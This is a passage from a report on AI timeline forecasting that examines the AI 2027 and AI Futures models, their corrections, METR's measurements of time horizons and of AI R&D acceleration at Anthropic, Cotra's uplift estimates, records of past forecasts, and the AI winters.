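The first argument is sound if one accepts the definition, but it shows only that the curve must bend eventually. The AI Futures Project grants that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end, though it thinks this is unlikely. Neither argument leads to the figure of 10 per cent. Lifland later estimated how hard various doublings would be, before working out what his estimates implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7 per cent less progress than the last, but his comparison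 of weeks with years implied 30 per cent. He acknowledged that his intuitions therefore don't fit a curve with a constant percentage. He kept that form because he had found nothing better that was equally simple, and chose a median of 8 per cent for the model's successor, the *AI Futures Model* (2025).

The forecasters replied to the 15-nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, they must have been harder when it was shorter. They would shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. Under the 10 per cent rule, the climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would then take about 160 years. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, although the original code did not work that way, and the reply makes the forecast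 depend even more on the assumed link between horizon and difficulty.

titotal had also objected that the 15 minutes had no uncertainty range. Here the forecasters were right that it would make little difference. If the true figure was 7.5 minutes, the exponential curve needs one more doubling, or 4.5 months, and the superexponential curve needs less than two months to make up the difference.

### Which corrections moved the date

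A commenter named Peter Johnson pointed out that the model hardly responded to the starting horizon, and Lifland revised it in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. Johnson suggested or inspired all the changes. Lifland and Jurkovic list each change's effect on Lifland's median for the time-horizon method.

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later |
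| Superexponential growth may begin at a longer horizon | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10 per cent | 1 month later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50 to 55 per cent | 1 month earlier |
| New forecasts of growth in staff and computation | none |

The separate effects do not add up exactly, because each comes from its own batch of simulations. Together they moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the interpolation error that titotal found added another nine months, which brought it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. The AI Futures Project considers this substantial but normal for a young field, and points out that 30 per cent is still a serious possibility. (Whether anyone should plan around such a number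 is a separate dispute.)

The largest change replaced the formula that tied the speed of research directly to how far AI had progressed. The new formula borrowed Davidson's assumption about returns to research, so further gains take more and more work. The next largest change was to the rule for when growth becomes superexponential. In the first version, a simulation was superexponential either from the start or never. In the revised version, as titotal describes it, a quarter of simulations are superexponential from the start and about 90 per cent eventually become so. The forecasters had become more confident that growth would turn superexponential, but the median moved later because the shift now mostly happened at longer horizons.

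Most of the 27-month shift therefore came from equations and code, to which Lifland and Jurkovic had attached no distribution. Their intervals had some value, since the original 80 per cent interval, from October 2025 to 2039, easily contained the corrected median. But a wide interval can contain the corrected median despite an error that nearly halves the probability of the event people care about, and the AI 2027 story depended on the probability for 2027.

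titotal had called the 10 per cent one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet adding uncertainty to it moved the median by only a month. Both findings can be true. In the table of waiting times, replacing 10 per cent with 5 delays a 10-year horizon by 14 months, and replacing it with 15 brings it forward by 9. A range that extends both ways largely cancels out in the median, and the exponential simulations don't use the number at all. Lifland's test measured the effect of not knowing the rate of bending, given odds for whether the curve bends. Changing the odds themselves is a different test. Someone who rules out the superexponential curve and keeps Lifland's central threshold starts from 73 months instead of 37.

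### What later measurements say about the bend

METR had compared three curves in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the trend. An exponential explained at least 96 per cent of the variation, while a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. METR rejected curves with more adjustable parameters because, with only 12 frontier models, they would probably have fitted the noise. The exponential's good fit does not rule out a gently bending curve, which looks almost exponential over a short stretch. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which argues for a competing hypothesis, points out that METR also treated each estimated horizon as exact when it fitted the exponential.

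Growth has since been faster than the seven-month trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196. The change of tasks alone thus made the recent acceleration look greater. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new and harder tasks, the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success.

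These figures allow a rough test of the two curves. The 50 per cent horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it would have reached 22 hours if it had doubled every 4.5 months, and 48 hours on the superexponential curve. Both predictions would be higher if they included AI's help with research. The measured 27 hours is closer to the exponential prediction. The comparison is loose, because the tasks changed and Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting the 80 per cent horizon, but it doesn't support the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Their 4.5-month doubling time has fit the data much better than the seven-month trend would have.

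*Think Fast* (2026) reached a similar result for a different kind of horizon, the length of task that models can do without writing out their reasoning. An exponential explained 87 per cent of the variation and a hyperbola explained 82 per cent, a gap too small to exclude the hyperbola. But the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity was unstable across resamples of the data, and a superexponential forecast depends on that date.

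Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether one doubling of the time horizon is comparable to another. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over time. But the 10 per cent rule requires the difficulty of a doubling to fall steadily, and it does not do so over the range that METR can measure. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow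 the same pattern. Jurkovic's threshold is 8 times as long as those tasks, and Lifland's is almost 700 times as long.

Even if growth in time horizons has clearly accelerated, the cause may be uncertain. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the change to a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success, and expected growth to slow once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Another possible cause is AI's own contribution to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.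 The AI 2027 model already includes that effect separately, so a forecaster who also treats the same acceleration as evidence that long tasks are inherently easier to master is counting it twice.

The forecasters' claim is about how the horizon grows with effective compute, but METR's chart plots the horizon against time. A rise from threefold to tenfold a year means the horizon's growth rate roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute also began to grow twice as fast, each order of magnitude of compute still adds the same number of doublings to the horizon, and the curve has not bent. If effective compute kept growing at its old pace, each order of magnitude now adds twice as many doublings. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know how fast algorithms improved before and after 2024, a coefficient the time-horizon method had seemed to make unnecessary.

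## The AI Futures Model (2025–2026): full distributions tested by events

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model, which brought that coefficient back and treated algorithmic progress as the output of research, much as Davidson had. The forecasters gave ranges for the uncertain inputs and published full distributions of dates, which they planned to revise every few months. In November 2026, an outside assessment of Anthropic pointed to a speed-up that was very unlikely under even their most aggressive distribution.

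### From coding to superintelligence

The simulation begins with the automation of coding. The forecasters extend METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches an Automated Coder (AC), meaning AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. They use this to estimate the effective compute an AC needs, and the rest of the model calculates when a developer will have that much. The date can be later than a plain extension of the trend suggests, because growth in chips, investment and staff may slow. It can also be earlier, because AI speeds up research and the forecasters expect the time horizon to grow superexponentially.

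Faster coding helps less and less once a company runs short of chips for experiments. The model therefore has a separate stage for research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. That stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

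From there the simulation continues to superintelligence, passing Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. How fast this happens depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs it does not, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling in research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. But his ranges are wide, and in 38 per cent of his simulations the doublings get faster.

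The AI Futures Project said that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The guesses include the time horizon an AC would need (Kokotajlo's median was three years of work at 80 per cent reliability), how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a typical researcher does, and how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

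With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. This speed-up was lower because the forecasters allowed for diminishing returns, corrected the interpolation error that titotal found, and used a new method that gave lower intermediate values. Slower growth in chips and staff, a limited supply of computation for experiments, and various updated estimates each added about a year.

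Both forecasters adjusted the model's forecast. Lifland's simulations put the median for an AC in late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data shortages, which the model does not represent. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model and thought it had proved right. Kokotajlo kept the median and widened the distribution in both directions. He intuitively expected earlier dates than the model produced, but mostly deferred to it.

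### Three revisions in eleven months

The table gives the forecasters' final views after such adjustments. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with them, published his first forecast in August.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | | late 2029 | |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
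| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | | mid-2028 | |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | | earlier by a similar amount | |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | | about the end of 2028 | |
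| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | | during 2027 | |
| November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. In December, their median for the current doubling time had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. He did so because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because a measurement required it. At his doubling time, that cut alone brings an exponential forecast forward by about six months.

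Before August, only some of the forecasters allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. From August on, they all assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, so the August row of the table is not strictly comparable with the ones above it.

All three revisions moved the dates earlier. Three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that the December model was too slow. The size of the last move is stronger evidence. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an AC by June 2027. Less than three months later, he thought a SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by the end of that year.

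### Three methods with one set of guesses

By August the forecasters no longer wanted the target to depend only on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people dispute how far the trend bends upwards. They added two other ways of setting the target, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

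Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1. In its simplest form, their method is

**months to an AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))**

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift at AC at 20x. The part of the uplift above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. The next table changes one of his inputs at a time, using alternatives that the forecasters discussed.

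| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of an AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift at AC of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 44 | spring 2030 |

The main advantage of uplift over time horizons is that disagreement about the target matters little. The greatest uncertainty is about its current value. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4x, while an earlier METR study had found only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

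The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. This implies that the amount above 1 doubles about every two months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. But the 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo argued that the trend is still sound if staff always exaggerate to the same degree. This is true if they inflate the amount above 1 by a constant factor, but other errors matter more when the starting value is so close to 1. If the true starting figure had been 1.5x, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of 2.

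For the revenue method, the forecasters relate the leading company's revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about how much the index was rising each year. They expected revenue growth to slow, so they assumed a five- to sevenfold increase each year. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. At sixfold yearly growth, changing that guess by a factor of three moves the forecast date by about seven months.

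All three methods gave similar dates for an AC. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and became slightly more confident. He said he had only guessed the inputs, without working out in advance what they implied. But the forecasters admitted that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own values for it.

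The three sources of data are at least partly separate, since a company's income does not depend on METR's tests. But all three methods use the model's assumptions about future growth in effective compute, so an error in those assumptions moves all three dates together. Kokotajlo also judged what horizon, uplift and revenue an AC would need when he already expected one within a few years. Someone with that expectation will find high thresholds implausible in all three cases, even without calculating the dates they imply. If the errors of three estimates have a correlation of 0.7, their average is only as informative as 1.25 independent estimates.

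The other forecasters provide a better check on the inputs. They used the same three methods but chose their own weights and final adjustments, and their median dates for an AC differed by up to 26 months. The choice of forecaster therefore mattered more than the choice of method. Halstead also thought the model was too confident. The model gave a 70 per cent chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, which he reduced to 60 and 80 per cent.

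### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a measurement that the forecasters had lacked of how much AI was speeding up AI research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

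The main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR's overall estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration applies to well-specified tasks.

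METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

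Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

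Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. These sources all draw on Anthropic's internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

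Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump, with the same rate of progress before and after. With unreleased models included, progress looks steadily faster, and the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### What the forecasters made of it

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 to AI gives the same figure:

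**1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72**

Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the real world was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure.

December's largest correction, which included fixing the interpolation error, had lowered the same quantity. If the 1.7x figure is right, that fix made the forecast less accurate, because the interpolation error had been offsetting another error.

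They then reran the existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. This updates the forecast on the new figure, and because each future keeps the inputs the computer drew for it, it also identifies which inputs are compatible with that figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, three months later. AI in these futures usually had better research taste, which in the median case already matched that of a typical human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later because many of the fastest futures no longer fitted.

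A filter like this can select only from futures the model can already produce. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 in every 10,000 reached 1.7x, and in those, several inputs happened to take extreme values together. If the model represents the real cause of the speed-up badly, the filter will keep futures in which the closest substitute among the inputs, such as taste, produces it, and the forecast will project that input forward.

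Because of correlations built into the model, the surprise also changes its forecasts for later stages. In the December version, 17 per cent of Lifland's simulations had a takeoff at least as explosive as in the AI 2027 model. Among those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35 per cent. Part of this link comes from the forecasters' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Evidence of fast early progress therefore raises the model's probability of a fast takeoff, although nobody has observed the later stages.

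Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filtered model alone. They also extended several simpler trends:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
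| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 |

The agreement has the same weakness as in August. Most of these methods use Anthropic's internal figures or METR's reading of them, so an error in either would change several rows at once.

The forecasters also tried to find out where the model had gone wrong by adjusting its inputs and changing its equations. One leading candidate was its treatment of AI coding just below the AC level. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, so the headline forecast of a SAR in 2027 came out before anyone knew which part of the model needed fixing.

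### What one surprise proves

A result with a 4 per cent chance does not discredit the model by itself, since a good model should miss about one in 25 such forecasts. But this forecast was central to the model and was made less than three months ahead.

The forecasters also calculated the 1.7x figure rather than observing it directly. They multiplied an uncertain acceleration by an uncertain share, and the next table shows how much the product changes when either factor changes.

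| Overall acceleration | AI's share 50 per cent | AI's share 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.45x | 1.7x |
| 2.8x (top of the interval) | 1.9x | 2.4x |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the forecasters often consult, had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x during the year, according to Mowshowitz. The row for all developers is close to that range.

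Bayes' rule shows roughly how much such noise matters. Suppose METR would arrive at a figure like 1.7x in 80 per cent of cases where AI's contribution really is that large, and in 10 per cent of cases where it is smaller, which would be false alarms. Someone who started with Kokotajlo's 4 per cent should then give a contribution that large a probability of only 25 per cent. If the false alarm rate is 2 per cent instead, the probability is about 62 per cent. Filtering the simulations on 1.7x amounts to assuming that false alarms never happen. METR's access to the redacted evidence is a reason to think they are rare, but outsiders cannot check this.

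The same arithmetic applies to the model itself. Suppose someone was 70 per cent confident in it, and a 1.7x speed-up had a 30 per cent chance under the rival view. Observing that speed-up with certainty would cut their confidence to 24 per cent. If false alarms occurred 10 per cent of the time, it would fall only to 49 per cent. The surprise is good evidence against the August inputs, but it does not by itself justify replacing them with whatever inputs best reproduce 1.7x.

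This calculation depends on a rival view, because an improbable event counts against a model only if some other account made it more likely. There was such a view in this case. Mowshowitz writes that the result did not surprise him, and that the published description of Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more six weeks earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that increased computation for experiments also helps explain the acceleration. He had largely endorsed METR's findings when they appeared, but changed his mind within weeks. METR had ruled out training computation as the main cause, but not computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model of Greenblatt's, using twice the trend level of experiment computation speeds up overall progress by 1.24x with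 no change in AI's help. Tadepalli expects the extra computation to explain about as much of the acceleration at Anthropic as AI's help does.

He also argues that evidence about AI research cannot show how long it takes to get from a SAR to TED-AI. Many people who forecast late dates expect that step to be slow because developers would need data from fields outside AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step as further progress of the same kind, so evidence of faster research moves its forecast dates for both milestones earlier.

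### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra's 2020 report assumed slow and steady algorithmic progress. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The day after it appeared, she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She reached that figure in four steps, and each needs a coefficient that nobody has measured well.

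| Step | Her result | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2x | METR's estimate is right and AI caused nearly all of the acceleration |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x to 3x, widened to 2x to 3x | How much of past progress came from algorithms |
| Labour uplift when the acceleration began | 4x to 9x | Labour and experiment computation matter equally, and computation stayed on trend |
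| Labour uplift now | about 10x | How quickly ideas get harder to find, and how long the acceleration has lasted |

If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra speed. Where s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, doubling the total requires them to improve

**1 + 1/s**

times as fast as before. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 therefore corresponds to a share between two thirds and a half. With the growth rates that Alexander used, 3.6 for physical computation and 3.0 for algorithms, s is 0.46 and the answer is 3.2. She widened the range downwards because METR's estimate and AI's share of the acceleration are both uncertain.

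Cotra then assumed that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment computation. With computation fixed, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. If labour has a weight of two thirds instead of a half, as in the study of OpenAI that Whitfill and Wu discuss, the required increase in labour falls to between 3x and 5x. With a weight of one third, it rises to between 8x and 27x. Tadepalli's objection applies here too. If Anthropic had twice as much computation for experiments as the old trend implied, Cotra's equation would imply only half the labour uplift.

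The last step accounts for diminishing returns, since AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raised her estimate to about 10x, which she called very uncertain. Davidson's research equation suggests how uncertain it is. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year and have now improved at 2.5 times that rate for six months, with no penalty for parallel work. Maintaining that pace then takes a labour uplift of about 9x if the returns to research are 5 and about 23x if they are 1.25, and both values of the returns fitted the same historical record.

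Cotra found support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12x. According to Tadepalli, the figure comes from emoji polls on the company's messaging system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. He objects that even 7x is implausible. Cotra's kind of uplift is like giving each researcher several days for every day that passes, which is worth far more than multiplying the staff by the same number. On Tadepalli's assumptions, a company with an uplift of 7x would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment computation, than its best AI models.

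OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was to give up 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computation, to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3x, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. The comparison leaves out whatever help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and OpenAI may be behind Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher, but those two reasons could hardly explain a gap between 1.3x and 12x.

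Estimates based on records of completed work also depend on assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. He had to assume that each line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. His figure is a lower bound that is consistent with Cotra's estimate but far from enough to confirm it.

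Cotra's general point holds despite most of these objections. In models like hers, doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling labour, whatever the exact coefficients. If 10x is hard to believe, then either AI did not cause most of the acceleration or progress did not double. She expects the acceleration to compound and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

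### How forecasters did without these models

These models have failed in some ways, but people don't seem to forecast better without them. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two similar milestones: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

Benjamin Todd (2026) compared shorter-term forecasts with about eighteen months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had published an essay on the case for AGI by 2030 and joined a forecasting panel, so he was also assessing his own predictions.

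| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030 | 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 per cent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
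| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd calculates that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd himself had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

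These five misses are closer to one large error than to five independent ones. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who expected the old trend to continue would have been too low on nearly every row of the table. Still, unaided judgement erred in the same direction as the AI Futures Model, so these results offer little reason to prefer unaided judgement.

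The AI 2027 story did comparatively well. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its numerical predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), calculating how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of the predicted pace. Overall, progress had run at about 65 per cent of that pace, or between 58 and 66 per cent depending on how they combined the categories. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent.

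By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Some of that rise reflects faster progress, but the forecasters had also dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computation. Kokotajlo also used the grade to forecast. The story begins in the spring of 2025 and has an AC 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75 per cent of that pace, the AC would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. He found the match with his other methods encouraging, though the story was largely his own.

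An average pace can also hide large differences. Todd notes that AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In the August grading, AI's speed-up of software research lagged far behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Three months later they judged AI's effect on the pace of progress to be five months ahead of schedule. That large a change probably reflects how poorly anyone could measure the quantity in August more than it reflects what happened between August and November.

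Time horizons, which METR does measure, moved much less. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November is close to the 4 months Kokotajlo had used since April, though well below the 5.5 months of December. They also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. When Kokotajlo published the December model, he worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people on. Forecasters would then be unable to tell whether the trend was still exponential. He thought coding uplift would be the better trend to extrapolate, if someone ran a careful study of it every six months.

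## The AI winters as evidence about future rates of progress

Most of the measurements behind these models start in 2012 or later, so they cover one long boom. AI research is about seventy years old, and histories of it usually include two AI winters, generally dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, when funding and interest fell sharply. Computers kept improving through both, which is a reason to distrust a forecast that gets its date from growth in computing.

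### The cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. American agencies wanted to read Russian documents quickly and had spent about $20 million on the research by the mid-1960s. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists under John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at higher cost than people. After the report, almost all American funding for machine translation ended.

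The mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Lighthill argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. The government then ended support for AI at most British universities. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

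In the United States, most AI funding came from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which gave it to a few laboratories with hardly any conditions. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military use. Legislators were worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and the quality of AI research had little to do with their decision. A year later, DARPA cancelled Carnegie Mellon University's $3 million-a-year speech recognition contract because its officials felt the researchers had promised more than they delivered.

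Haigh doubts that this amounted to a winter. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23 per cent a year, and the term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print. The cuts hit a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Membership is a poor measure of progress, but in those years researchers also developed the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from interviews with specialists.

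### The bust after 1987

Expert systems set off a commercial boom. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out the parts needed for each customer's order, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments also funded the field. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, and the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over ten years. Britain set aside £350 million.

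In 1984, at the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to a conference of AI researchers. Within five years, self-driving vehicles and the Japanese project would fail, every start-up would collapse, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, events had largely matched this worst case by the end of the decade.

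Progress in hardware caused part of the winter. Many AI companies had bought Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run the programming language that AI researchers preferred. By 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for less, and the half-billion-dollar market for Lisp machines disappeared within a year.

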